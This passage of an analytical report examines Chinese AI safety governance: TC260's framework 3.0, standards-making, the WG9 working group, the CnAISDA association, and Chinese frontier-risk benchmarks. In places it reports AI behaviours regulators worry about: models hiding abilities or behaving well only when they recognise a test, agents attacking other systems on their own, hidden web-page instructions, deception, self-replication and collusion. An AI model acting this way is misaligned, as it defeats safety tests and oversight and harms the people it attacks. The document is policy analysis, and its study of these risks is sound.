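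Two years earlier, TC260 had presented loss of control mainly as a future risk from self-aware machines. It now classes these behaviours as risks inherent in the model and concludes that they threaten the validity of safety tests. The filing process relies on question banks, so a model that hid its abilities, or behaved well only when it recognised a test, could pass easily.

TC260 also gives cyberattacks their own heading. It expects that people with little skill will launch complex attacks by instructing a model in ordinary language, and that defences based on fixed rules will fall behind. It adds that an agent with a legitimate task might decide on its own to attack another system. TC260 is franker about open models than it was in 2025, saying that users can remove or weaken the safeguards and that the developer cannot patch every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders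 struggle to audit their safety mechanisms.

Agents receive the most new attention. An appendix on managing their risks fills nine of the roughly 48 pages of the Chinese text. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the change in a programme by the state broadcaster, 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen said that since late 2025 large models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that what they did online now had effects in the physical world.

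Concern about biology seems to have grown in the same period. Four days before the release, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* ran a headline saying that China's AI regulator had flagged risks of loss of control and of AI combined with biology.

Version 3.0 still aims to promote AI as well as restrain it. It calls innovation the "first priority", and lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. TC260 promises to study principles on catastrophic risks that people could agree on, but does not yet claim to have them.

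The grading system keeps the three factors from 2025, but a model's grade depends heavily on how regulators combine them. Suppose a regulator scores each factor from 1 to 5. An unreleased frontier model that only 50 engineers use might get 5 for intelligence and 1 for each of the other factors, an average of 2.3. A customer-service chatbot that scored 3 on every factor would average 3 and be rated more dangerous. If the regulator used the highest score instead, the frontier model would get 5 and the chatbot 3. These scores are invented, but anyone writing a grading standard would have to choose how to combine the factors.

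Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to prepare version 3.0, told state television that companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would review them and carry out spot checks. Li did not name the third parties. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said China urgently needed regular professional testing for poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safeguards. If the CAC's own specialists still see gaps in these relatively familiar tests, the CAC is unlikely to have a full programme for detecting deception.

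### Who wrote the framework

The CAC guided all three versions, but the organisations doing the work changed. TC260 led version 1.0 and gathered suggestions from across the AI community. CNCERT organised the drafting of version 2.0, according to the CAC's notice, translated by Geopolitechs. TC260 took over again for version 3.0, and the release notice published by Xinhua names only two other participants, both CAC bodies.

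The acknowledgements in version 2.0 suggest a wide coalition. According to Sheehan and Singer, they list China's most influential technical organisations with government ties, leading laboratories and universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. These groups gave the CAC expertise it lacks, and in return they could influence the standards that might follow.

An acknowledgement is weak evidence that a ministry agreed to the framework, however. An engineer from an MIIT institute can comment on a draft without committing MIIT to a new test, and no ministry co-signed the framework, whereas six agencies co-signed the CAC's generative AI rules. The framework looks more like a CAC project with many outside contributors than an agreement among equal agencies. Some reports overstate its status. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes version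 3.0 to "the Chinese government", although a standards committee published it.

Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 of the framework was meant mainly for Chinese readers, which makes it better evidence of what Chinese regulators may do next. Although TC260 published an official English translation and the text calls for international cooperation, the launch took place at a domestic event, a week before a United Nations meeting where China promoted a different AI initiative. Version 1.0 had also led to Chinese standards within months.

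### How a standard is made and gains legal force

A national standard begins as a proposal, usually from an agency, institute or company. A TC260 working group discusses it, and the national standards administration approves the project. The drafters then publish a version for comment, normally for at least 60 days, revise it and submit it to the committee.

Under the general rules for Chinese standards committees, at least three quarters of the members must vote. Two thirds of those voting must approve the draft, and no more than a quarter may oppose it. If 60 members of an 80-member committee vote, 16 objections would defeat the draft even if the other 44 voters approved, so a fifth of the membership could block it. This is still easier than getting every ministry to consent. If the draft passes, the standards administration reviews, numbers and publishes it.

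A mandatory standard must concern a matter such as health, safety or national security. A central government department proposes the standard and organises its drafting. Once it takes effect, companies may not sell products or provide services that fail to meet it.

| Document | Issuer | Force | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | TC260 | Guidance | Versions 1.0 to 3.0 |
| Practice guide | TC260's secretariat | Guidance, which regulators may use for tests | Safe use of AI applications |
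| Industry standard | A ministry such as MIIT | Voluntary | Secure connections between models and tools |
| Recommended national standard | National standards authorities | Voluntary unless a rule or regulator relies on it | GB/T 45654-2025 |
| Mandatory national standard | National standards authorities | Binding | Labels on AI-generated content |

A voluntary document can gain force when a regulation refers to it or a regulator uses it to judge applications, as the CAC does with GB/T 45654-2025. *TC260 Standards Week 2026*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, gives the example of internet-connected cameras. In November 2025 the CAC published draft measures for a cybersecurity label. In March 2026 TC260's secretariat circulated a practice guide as the basis for testing cameras under the scheme. Within weeks, a TC260 working group was discussing a national standard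 to support it.

The framework could influence regulators even before this happens. Wen told 央视新闻 that version 3.0 is not mandatory but gives supervisors a ruler for measuring companies. A cautious company might follow it for that reason or to win customers' trust, but a company that ignored only the framework would not be breaking any rule.

The CAC has also begun to use mandatory standards for AI. In December 2025 it published draft rules for services that imitate human companions, and issued the final rules in April 2026. TC260 is writing a mandatory standard to accompany them and hopes to have it approved in April 2027. A year's gap may be tolerable for companion chatbots, but a frontier developer could release several models in that time.

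Another proposed mandatory standard is more relevant to loss of control. The CAC wants basic security requirements for agents, and China Mobile is leading the drafting. According to SESEC, the draft includes human intervention in high-risk operations, records of what the agent did, and emergency shutdown. It covers agents that use tools to carry out tasks for users, on their devices or in the cloud. A model still in internal testing appears to fall outside this scope. Some participants objected that "agent" had no clear definition and that binding rules could hinder an immature technology. Their objections somewhat support the explanation that responsibilities are unsettled because AI is young.

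Sheehan and Singer expect China to convert its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States has with its own voluntary guidance on AI risks. TC260 drafted a plan for AI safety standards four months after version 1.0 of the framework, and standards for labelling AI-generated content soon took effect. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* found that TC260 had not updated the plan by April 2026, seven months after version 2.0. The rules that advanced fastest concerned content, where the CAC already had experience and authority.

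TC260's guide to AI emergencies, published in September 2025, covers how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents, but AI Safety in China noted that it, too, did not explicitly address frontier risks. A group of legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed legally requiring developers to monitor and assess foundation models for extreme risks and to take technical measures against a catastrophic loss of control.

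### Why an MIIT institute runs TC260's office

TC260 follows the CAC, but SESEC identifies its secretariat as the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to MIIT. The arrangement has historical roots, since TC260 dates from 2002, more than a decade before the CAC took its present form, and CESI had long experience with information technology standards. In 2016 the CAC and the national standards authorities gave TC260 technical responsibility for all national cybersecurity standards, with the standards administration leading and the CAC coordinating.

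CESI's engineers therefore work on an agenda that the CAC largely sets, while MIIT remains their parent ministry. In Chinese officials' terms, their tie to MIIT resembles a leadership relation and their tie to the CAC a professional relation. The secretariat handles proposals, drafts and comments, so CESI sees a standard early and can influence its wording. But the CAC writes the regulations that give many of these standards force, and it can turn to its own technical bodies, as it did for versions 2.0 and 3.0.

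This system can bring together many organisations. A draft practice guide that the secretariat published in January 2026 lists 22 drafters, with CESI first. They include CNCERT, the CAC's data centre, two other MIIT institutes, an MSS evaluation centre, and information centres for health, education and emergency management. Two state banks and companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Xiaomi also took part. The guide covers the safe use of AI applications, which concerns all of them. A test for pathogens or nuclear materials would need a smaller group with more specialised knowledge.

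### The working group on AI safety

On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced a new working group, WG9, to develop AI safety standards. A group on emerging technologies had previously done most of this work, alongside subjects such as quantum computing. The new group can give AI its full attention, and its leadership comes from several rival parts of the state:

| Position | Person | Institution | Parent or patron |
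|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Lab | State-backed laboratory |
| Vice-chair | Zhang Zhen | CNCERT | CAC |
| Vice-chair | Wei Kai | CAICT | MIIT |
| Vice-chair | Sheng Xiaobao | Third Research Institute | Ministry of Public Security |
| Vice-chair | Hou Yuanwei | China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center | MSS |

The four vice-chairs give each main regulator or security agency a seat, much as Bo Yibo divided the top posts in the Shanghai shipyard corporation between two ministries. Their appointment is better evidence of coalition-building than the framework's acknowledgements, because the vice-chairs have continuing roles. But TC260 may simply have chosen institutions with relevant skills. No vice-chair comes from the health or nuclear authorities, whose specialists would know most about two of the extreme risks. Zhou leads the group that writes the standards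 while his laboratory builds and evaluates models, so he has interests on both sides.

WG9 had 89 member organisations at its first meeting on 31 March, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens, so foreign companies can see some of the work and comment on it. Concordia AI reports that Zhou used the meeting to call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's evaluation results.

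The group discussed eight new proposals and five standards already under way. At its second meeting, in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, it considered 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). More than 350 representatives from over 200 organisations attended. These figures show broad interest in AI standards, but not all 16 are standards for extreme risks. TC260's six priorities for 2026 were grading AI applications, measuring organisations' safety capabilities, companion services, agents, safeguards, and data protection. Work on agents and safeguards could reduce extreme risks, but none of the six priorities is specifically about weapons or loss of control.

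TC260 has published a 90-page report on agents that identifies 11 security threats, mostly immediate ones such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. The report also recommends limiting agents' autonomy and providing ways to intervene, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* interprets as a sign of some concern about loss of control. Such controls are useful whether or not a regulator takes the more extreme scenarios seriously.

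### MIIT's parallel standards

MIIT has its own channels for setting standards. In December 2024 it set up a technical committee for AI industry standards, with the secretariat at CAICT. The committee covers evaluation, which TC260 also covers. In March 2026, according to National Business Daily, MIIT sought comments on 121 planned industry standards, including one on the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools. WG9 and TC260's data security group were discussing standards for agents at about the same time.

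Chinese law allows ministries to write industry standards where no suitable national standard exists. MIIT therefore has a reason to move early on a new subject, and TC260 can later replace MIIT's standard with a national one. The two also have different priorities. The national plan for AI industry standards, translated by CSET, gives "seizing the development opportunities in the AI industry" as its goal, whereas TC260 starts with security. A test designed for MIIT's purposes might put more weight on reliability and commercial use.

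CAICT also works through its AI Industry Alliance. In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed the alliance's commitments on agent safety. The alliance has tested cloud services that run agents and collected examples of good practice. These activities can spread quickly because companies join voluntarily and no other ministry has to approve them, but the alliance cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

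The competition extends to frameworks. CAICT published an AI safety framework in 2022, two years before TC260 published its own. In a January 2026 report on AI safety governance, CAICT said that industry urgently needed a comprehensive framework for action, although TC260 had released version 2.0 of its framework only four months earlier. CAICT may have wanted to give companies more practical advice, but the report also helped MIIT's institute stay prominent in the field. Wei Kai of CAICT also became a vice-chair of WG9, so MIIT's side evidently helps to run TC260 while competing with it.

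The institutions may also disagree about priorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT, that acknowledged the risk of losing control over AI but considered it unlikely in the near term and gave it medium-to-low priority. TC260 had just made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. Both positions are reasonable for bodies with limited staff, but they would lead to different testing programmes.

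### What Xi and the security minister changed

Xi Jinping gave the subject more political weight in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says it contains his first known reference to loss of control specifically over AI. He had raised similar concerns about future technologies in general at a Politburo study session in January. Arcesati cautions that the speech does not show that China's leaders share Western researchers' fears about AI pursuing its own goals. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech had used a broader idea of human control, which included protecting human judgement.

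Xi also spoke of "inherent and secondary" risks, the same terms that TC260 uses for two of its three categories. His speechwriters may have taken the terms from the committee, although other officials use them too. Xi's influence on the committee is clearer. He called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and an emergency response system. Two months later, version 3.0's principle on preventing loss of control included all four, along with his demand that AI always remain under human control.

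Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China predicted that the speech would lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what developers may release. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group was more cautious, noting that China still placed only modest requirements on foundation models. So far, Version 3.0 fits Lu's assessment better, because it strengthened the warnings without requiring a test.

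The speech also did not settle which agency should run one. At the same conference, the CAC issued an initiative on the global governance of agents and the NDRC issued a plan for international cooperation on AI development. Each promoted its own kind of work. A general call for action gives both agencies a reason to ask for more staff and a larger role.

In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, in an article for a magazine published by the CAC (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). He listed effects on fields including political security, espionage, data, technology, social governance and military affairs. He also warned that hostile forces were using AI to spread rumours, and called this a direct threat to China's political and ideological security. A system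 that broad would give the MSS grounds to join almost any discussion of AI risk. It could also steer money and attention back towards political content and foreign enemies.

Chen cannot assign the task to his own ministry or give orders to the CAC or MIIT. He may have published in a CAC magazine because the agencies were cooperating, or because he wanted to persuade CAC officials. Either way, his article carries less weight than an order from Xi or a decision by a Party commission would.

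The agencies had already shown how they respond to a new danger when nobody is clearly in charge. In early 2026, an AI agent program called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China. MIIT's vulnerability database published a warning on 5 February. CNCERT followed in mid-March with advice about hidden instructions on web pages, and a week later the MSS published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" that warned about misinformation. TC260 drafted a guide to using the program safely, while the AI Industry Alliance tested cloud providers. Users received a lot of useful advice, some of it complementary. If a frontier model were dangerous, though, several warnings after its release would be a poor substitute for deciding beforehand whether to release it.

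Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, have proposed a permanent Open Source AI Risk Assessment Center, according to Concordia AI's summary of their paper. Industry, safety experts and regulators would agree on common methods there, and the centre would sort open models into three risk levels according to their abilities and how far they could spread. This could end some of the duplication, but either one of the agencies would have to house the centre or all of them would have to accept a new body that none of them controlled.

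## How a proposed AI safety institute became an association

Chinese officials had faced much the same choice in 2024, when prominent scientists asked for a national AI safety institute and several bodies reportedly wanted to control it. The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of eight existing institutions that kept their own staff and still reported to their own superiors. This is the closest there is to a directly reported case of Chinese bodies bargaining over evaluation, but much of what outsiders know about it is second-hand.

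### The wish to join an international network

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit on advanced AI at Bletchley Park in England. China sent a delegation led by a vice-minister of science and technology and signed the summit's declaration. The main study of CnAISDA's origins, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), finds that the new institutes gave some leading Chinese AI experts the idea of setting up a counterpart.

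China took part in the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the statement in which other governments agreed to build an international network of institutes. The United States was to host the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. According to Sheehan, China did not want to be excluded, and foreign AI policy specialists told the Chinese side that it would need an institute to be considered for an invitation. But Kenya and Australia were invited without having institutes, as Elmgren and Guest pointed out that November in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*

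Chinese experts publicly lobbied for an institute that summer. In June, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea at a conference held by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). In July, two senior Tsinghua scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, called for an institute that could take part in the network. Yao is the only Turing Award winner in China, and Xi Jinping has praised his work in a public letter. The award is the highest prize in computer science.

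The same month, the Party leadership's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for the next five years, called for "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The plenum's decision listed this goal with public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, and did not mention an institute. The official explanation referred to jobs, privacy and international norms, but a senior Jiangsu provincial official, writing in the People's Daily, linked the goal to research on controlling general-purpose models. Many observers expected China to create an institute to test frontier models domestically.

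### The contest over ownership

Shanghai and Beijing had already begun to compete. A Shanghai group started work in July 2024. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) dates the launch of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance to September 2024, although February 2025 also appears as its founding date. The Beijing institute shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted a meeting with the British institute in October. Elmgren and Guest thought both groups were "not-so-subtly vying for a promotion to the national level".

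Zeng Yi, the head of the Beijing institute, was also promoting a network. He had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In a United Nations speech that September, more than four months before CnAISDA's launch, he showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to an AI safety institute. That name is a literal translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA later used. An anonymous website with the same Chinese name also existed by then.

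Sheehan writes that the bureaucracy debated the proposal through the late summer and autumn, and that he "was told" parts of it were also competing to own the new body, though he doesn't name them. Several agencies had a plausible claim: the CAC ran the compulsory tests, MIIT had CAICT's engineers, and MOST had represented China at Bletchley Park. Elmgren and Guest observed that foreign institutes varied so much that China had no fixed model to follow. That left rivals more to argue about, and unclear rules are one of Lieberthal's conditions for bargaining.

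China had no institute in time for the San Francisco meetings, and the organisers did not invite it, although individual Chinese experts joined some of them. The network began with ten members, including the European Union, Japan and Singapore. DigiChina recorded three explanations that observers gave privately for China's absence, of which only the first involves bargaining among Chinese agencies. Bureaucratic friction might have delayed an institute, the organisers might have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials might have feared announcing an institute and then being refused entry.

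### Eight institutions under one name

CnAISDA appeared in early February 2025 on an English-language website with many broken links. It launched on 11 February at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the event, introduced it as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, which would represent the country in talks with the other institutes. According to the organisers' account, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, the members had the Chinese government's support. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who became CnAISDA's main public advocate, made the same claim. But no government representative had yet publicly endorsed CnAISDA when Concordia AI covered the launch in *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

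The table combines the membership list with descriptions by Singer and colleagues, Elmgren and Guest and Concordia AI.

| Member | Type or parent body | What it brought |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | Yao and Xue, foreign contacts, a postal address |
| Peking University | University | Research on aligning models with human values |
| Institute of Automation | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi's work on AI ethics and safety |
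| BAAI | State-backed laboratory | Model testing, dialogues with Western scientists |
| Shanghai AI Lab | State-backed laboratory | Model building and safety tests |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | State-backed laboratory | Research under Yao, help with the Paris launch |
| CAICT | MIIT | Model testing, standards, contacts with companies |
| CCID | MIIT | Industrial policy, experience of running industry bodies |

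Some of these strengths were complementary. BAAI had foreign contacts, while the Shanghai AI Lab had done little abroad, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*.

CCID is the most surprising member because it has little connection to AI. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industrial development as a counterweight to the safety researchers.

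Neither of the city bodies that had competed for the national role is on the list, though Shanghai has two members and Zeng joined through his institute at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. No institution under the CAC is a member, despite the CAC's role in testing, while MIIT has two members. If CnAISDA belongs to the NDRC, as Sheehan and others heard, its government testers work for a different ministry.

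Even the name looks like a compromise. "Safety" comes before "development" in CnAISDA's English name but after it in the Chinese one, a difference that Singer and colleagues think may be meant to suit the two audiences. The Chinese name uses the word for "network" where the English uses "association", possibly to avoid confusion with the international network of institutes.

### What the network gave its members and what it lacked

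CnAISDA was quick to set up because it was a network and needed only the agreement of existing institutions. A new agency would have needed a rank, a budget, staff and a parent body. Three months after missing the San Francisco meeting, China could present CnAISDA at the Paris summit, which Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing attended as Xi's special representative.

Each member kept its independence and its own tests, and the government avoided having to "pick winners", as Singer and colleagues put it. Foreign governments gained a single point of contact at Tsinghua. Elmgren and Guest had warned that without one, foreigners would have to work out which Chinese organisations had authority.

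The scientists who had lobbied for an institute gained a platform. Singer and colleagues call them policy entrepreneurs, like the dam opponents in Mertha's study. The scientists could offer officials a place in an international group, and a body that represented China abroad was enough for that.

CnAISDA had almost none of the resources needed to test models. The British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research team or budget at CnAISDA. Someone who attended several of the summit's side events described CnAISDA in Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* as a loose network without a secretariat or executive body, and doubted that it would evaluate models in the near future.

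The association also had no legal mandate and no right of access to any company's models. If a member institution persuaded a developer to share an unreleased model, the arrangement would be with that member, not the association. The "single name" was also less useful than it looked, because one of the eight members, BAAI, was on the US trade blacklist, which made Americans more wary of dealing with it.

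The founding document calls for the world to be able to curb dangerous models and urges scientists and governments to agree on red lines, but neither its English nor its Chinese text gives CnAISDA a testing programme of its own. The English text proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text asks for warnings about such systems but does not mention thresholds, so it commits nobody to a measurable limit.

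### How far the evidence supports bargaining

The rivalry between the two cities is fairly well documented. Their institutes and Zeng's slide are public, and Elmgren and Guest described the competition before anyone knew the result. There is much less evidence of a contest among ministries. In November 2024, Elmgren and Guest wrote only that similar manoeuvring "may be happening" inside the party-state. Sheehan made a firmer claim in 2026, based on what unnamed people told him. Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews, but for autumn 2024 they report rumours and apparent bids, and they treat the NDRC's sponsorship as a possibility.

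These accounts are also less independent than they look. Elmgren and Guest wrote the 2024 article and, with Singer, the 2025 study. Sheehan, who often writes with Singer, commented on drafts of that study. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which Elmgren, Guest and Singer published in AI Frontiers in October 2025, repeated the argument about not picking winners. Several publications may therefore draw on the same few conversations. Some of the Chinese experts most willing to talk to foreign researchers probably wanted an institute, and they would have their own view of who obstructed it.

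Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, rejects the idea that China failed to build a single institute. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he argues that the distributed model "is not an accident" and that Beijing also governs semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology through overlapping institutions. This pattern would fit a deliberate choice to divide responsibility, but the bargaining theory predicts it too, because many of the same ministries are involved in each of these fields. We can't choose between the two explanations without knowing what the leadership asked for in 2024, which no published source reports.

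Caution could also explain the result. China did not know whether the network would admit it, and if it was refused, it would lose little by having set up a body without staff or a budget. Such a body would also not burden Chinese developers at a time when the leadership was celebrating DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. Geopolitechs suggested that the government might not have decided what it wanted, or might have been content to leave things as they were.

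Canada, France and India also chose networks, sharing the work among existing organisations, so a network alone is weak evidence of anything peculiar to Chinese politics. China is unlikely to have copied France or India, since both announced their institutes in January 2025, four months after Zeng's slide. The three governments may have wanted to use laboratories that already had experts, or their agencies may also have struggled to agree on who should own the institute.

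The association's membership is better evidence of bargaining than its form as an association. If officials had wanted only a channel to foreign institutes, Tsinghua alone could have provided it. Including CCID and giving MIIT two places makes more sense if somebody was balancing interests. This evidence is not conclusive, because a long list of famous institutions also impresses foreigners.

Bargaining probably influenced who joined CnAISDA. There is less evidence that it also made CnAISDA weak. No published account describes ministries scaling back a plan for a testing agency with legal powers, and CnAISDA was adequate for the diplomatic purpose its supporters had stressed. A leaked draft of such a plan, with the ministries' objections, would greatly strengthen the case that bargaining weakened CnAISDA.

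### From Paris to the summer of 2026

CnAISDA's first major public activity after its launch was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where it organised a three-hour plenary on development and safety. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), this was the first of the conference's flagship sessions to focus explicitly on safety. The session included the release of revised safety commitments by Chinese companies. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CnAISDA also held a public forum, which CGTN's *Live* (2025) covered for the state broadcaster's foreign audience.

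Huo Fupeng, who directs an innovation centre at the NDRC, told the plenary that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI identifies this as the first public confirmation by an official. Huo's statement makes the reports that CnAISDA sits under the NDRC somewhat more credible, but he did not say who supervises it.

Singer and colleagues had expected the conference to be an early test of CnAISDA's influence in China. The conference issued an action plan that called for shared testing platforms and mutual recognition of safety tests, but did not publicly assign the work to CnAISDA or any government body. Three months later, AI Frontiers reported that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese.

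China's leaders meanwhile put more diplomatic effort into the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization than into CnAISDA. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at the 2025 conference, and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed its founding agreement with representatives of 28 other countries on 16 July 2026. It has its headquarters in Shanghai and concentrates on training and infrastructure for developing countries. Unlike CnAISDA, it is a formal intergovernmental body.

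CnAISDA turned towards evaluation that summer. On 18 July 2026 it held a closed-door workshop in Shanghai on testing frontier models and setting standards. The more than 70 participants included conference delegates from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore. Yao described his Tsinghua team's work on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Lab presented a framework for grading how mature an organisation's safety work is.

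The organisers' report, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), says CnAISDA will continue to advance research on evaluation, promote safety standards and represent China abroad. That role is broader than the one Xue announced in Paris, but the report lists the same eight institutions and mentions no new staff, money or legal powers. The participants discussed the proper role of AI safety institutions, which suggests that the question was still open 17 months after the launch. Sheehan, writing after the Trump-Xi summit of May 2026, could not tell whether CnAISDA had any power beyond that of its members.

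There are clearer signs that technical work is concentrating in one member, the Shanghai AI Lab. In Graylin and colleagues, Triolo describes it as China's closest analogue to an engineering-focused evaluation laboratory. In his view, the lab builds the testing tools, while Tsinghua and Zeng's Beijing institute define which risks to test for. He also finds little public evidence that the lab has a legal right to examine companies' unreleased models, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. Triolo took part in the conference and is optimistic about it, but Alvin Wang Graylin, reporting on the same event, found that regulators were still mainly concerned with content and that the leading developers generally treated safety as a matter of compliance.

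Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab and Wei Kai of CAICT, two of CnAISDA's member institutions, are both listed as leaders on CnAISDA's website. They also help lead TC260's new working group on AI safety, which puts them closer to the regulators. If either institution gains a formal role in testing models before release, that role will more likely come through TC260 than through CnAISDA.

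## What published Chinese tests have measured

The Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, whose specialists help lead TC260's working group, each run a programme for testing AI models, as does Concordia AI. A second MIIT institute began building its own benchmark in July 2026. These evaluators have published much about cyberattacks, less about biology and chemistry, and apparently nothing about nuclear weapons. They sometimes reach opposite conclusions about models from the same company, mostly because they measure different things.

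### The programmes and what they cover

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 to test content, resistance to deliberate attacks and the safety of applications. In 2025 it published results only on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and on models that write code. Version 2.0, released on 10 February 2026, added tests for particular industries, for agents and for "frontier safety", which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI found that the tests CAICT had announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. CAICT's first results that year were for agents that run on users' own devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

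The Shanghai AI Lab tests models against the risk framework it wrote with Concordia AI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) reported the first results, which covered 18 models and seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion among AI agents. An update with the same title (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covered 13 newer models and five of the seven risks, leaving out biological and chemical dangers and collusion among agents. Both times, the lab chose from models available before a cut-off date, so it was not checking unreleased models for their developers.

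Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers. It monitors risks in four areas, cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, and scores models mainly with existing benchmarks. Its first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Concordia published the report for the first quarter of 2026 on 29 May and launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July.

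*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, tested more than twenty models on subjects ranging from robots to catastrophic risks and found widespread weaknesses. The paper and the Shanghai update are both dated 15 February 2026, five days after CAICT released version 2.0. Three state-backed institutions therefore published broad sets of safety tests within a week.

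In July the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which belongs to MIIT, invited companies and experts to help build another benchmark. It said existing frameworks did not meet complex governance needs and that industry needed a standard platform for compliance. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The centre plans to cover 31 risks in five categories. The standard behind the CAC's filing test also has 31 risks in five categories, so the centre is probably building a second test of the same risks.

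| Risk | CAICT | Shanghai AI Lab | Concordia AI | New MIIT benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Coding models, 2025 | 2025 and 2026 | Since 2025 | Not among the six dimensions |
| Biology and chemistry | "Dangerous fields" added to the benchmark in 2026 | 2025 only | Since 2025 | Not among the six dimensions |
| Nuclear weapons | No known results | Not listed | Not listed | Not among the six dimensions |
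| Deception and loss of control | Added to the benchmark in 2026 | 2025 and 2026 | Since 2025 | Not among the six dimensions |

### How a score becomes a warning

The Shanghai AI Lab's framework sets two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an outcome that society should not accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to one. Evaluators draw these lines by considering where people would use the model, who might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine release with monitoring, while one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model reaches the red zone, its developer should suspend development or release until the risk is under control.

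None of the 18 models the Shanghai AI Lab tested in 2025 crossed a red line. All of them stayed below the yellow line for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The lab also found that newer models were getting gradually worse safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. The summary table in the 2026 update no longer has a column for zones, which makes it harder to see whether models have moved closer to a red line. The lab has no power to make Alibaba or OpenAI suspend anything.

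Concordia AI gives each model one score for capability and another for safety. Its risk index is highest for models that are capable but poorly protected. In its first report, summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the highest index had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The highest index is set by the riskiest model released so far, so it cannot fall even if every developer improves. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, however, rose and then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry.

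The newsletter AI Safety in China reported in August 2026 that the indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had replaced the first version of its platform less than a month earlier. If the new version changed the tests or the formula, part of the increase may reflect those changes rather than changes in the models.

### Cyberattacks

CAICT tested whether 15 open coding models would help someone attack a computer. Nine of the models came from Alibaba, four from Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) and two from DeepSeek. The models had to write code from a description, rewrite existing code or explain what a piece of code did.

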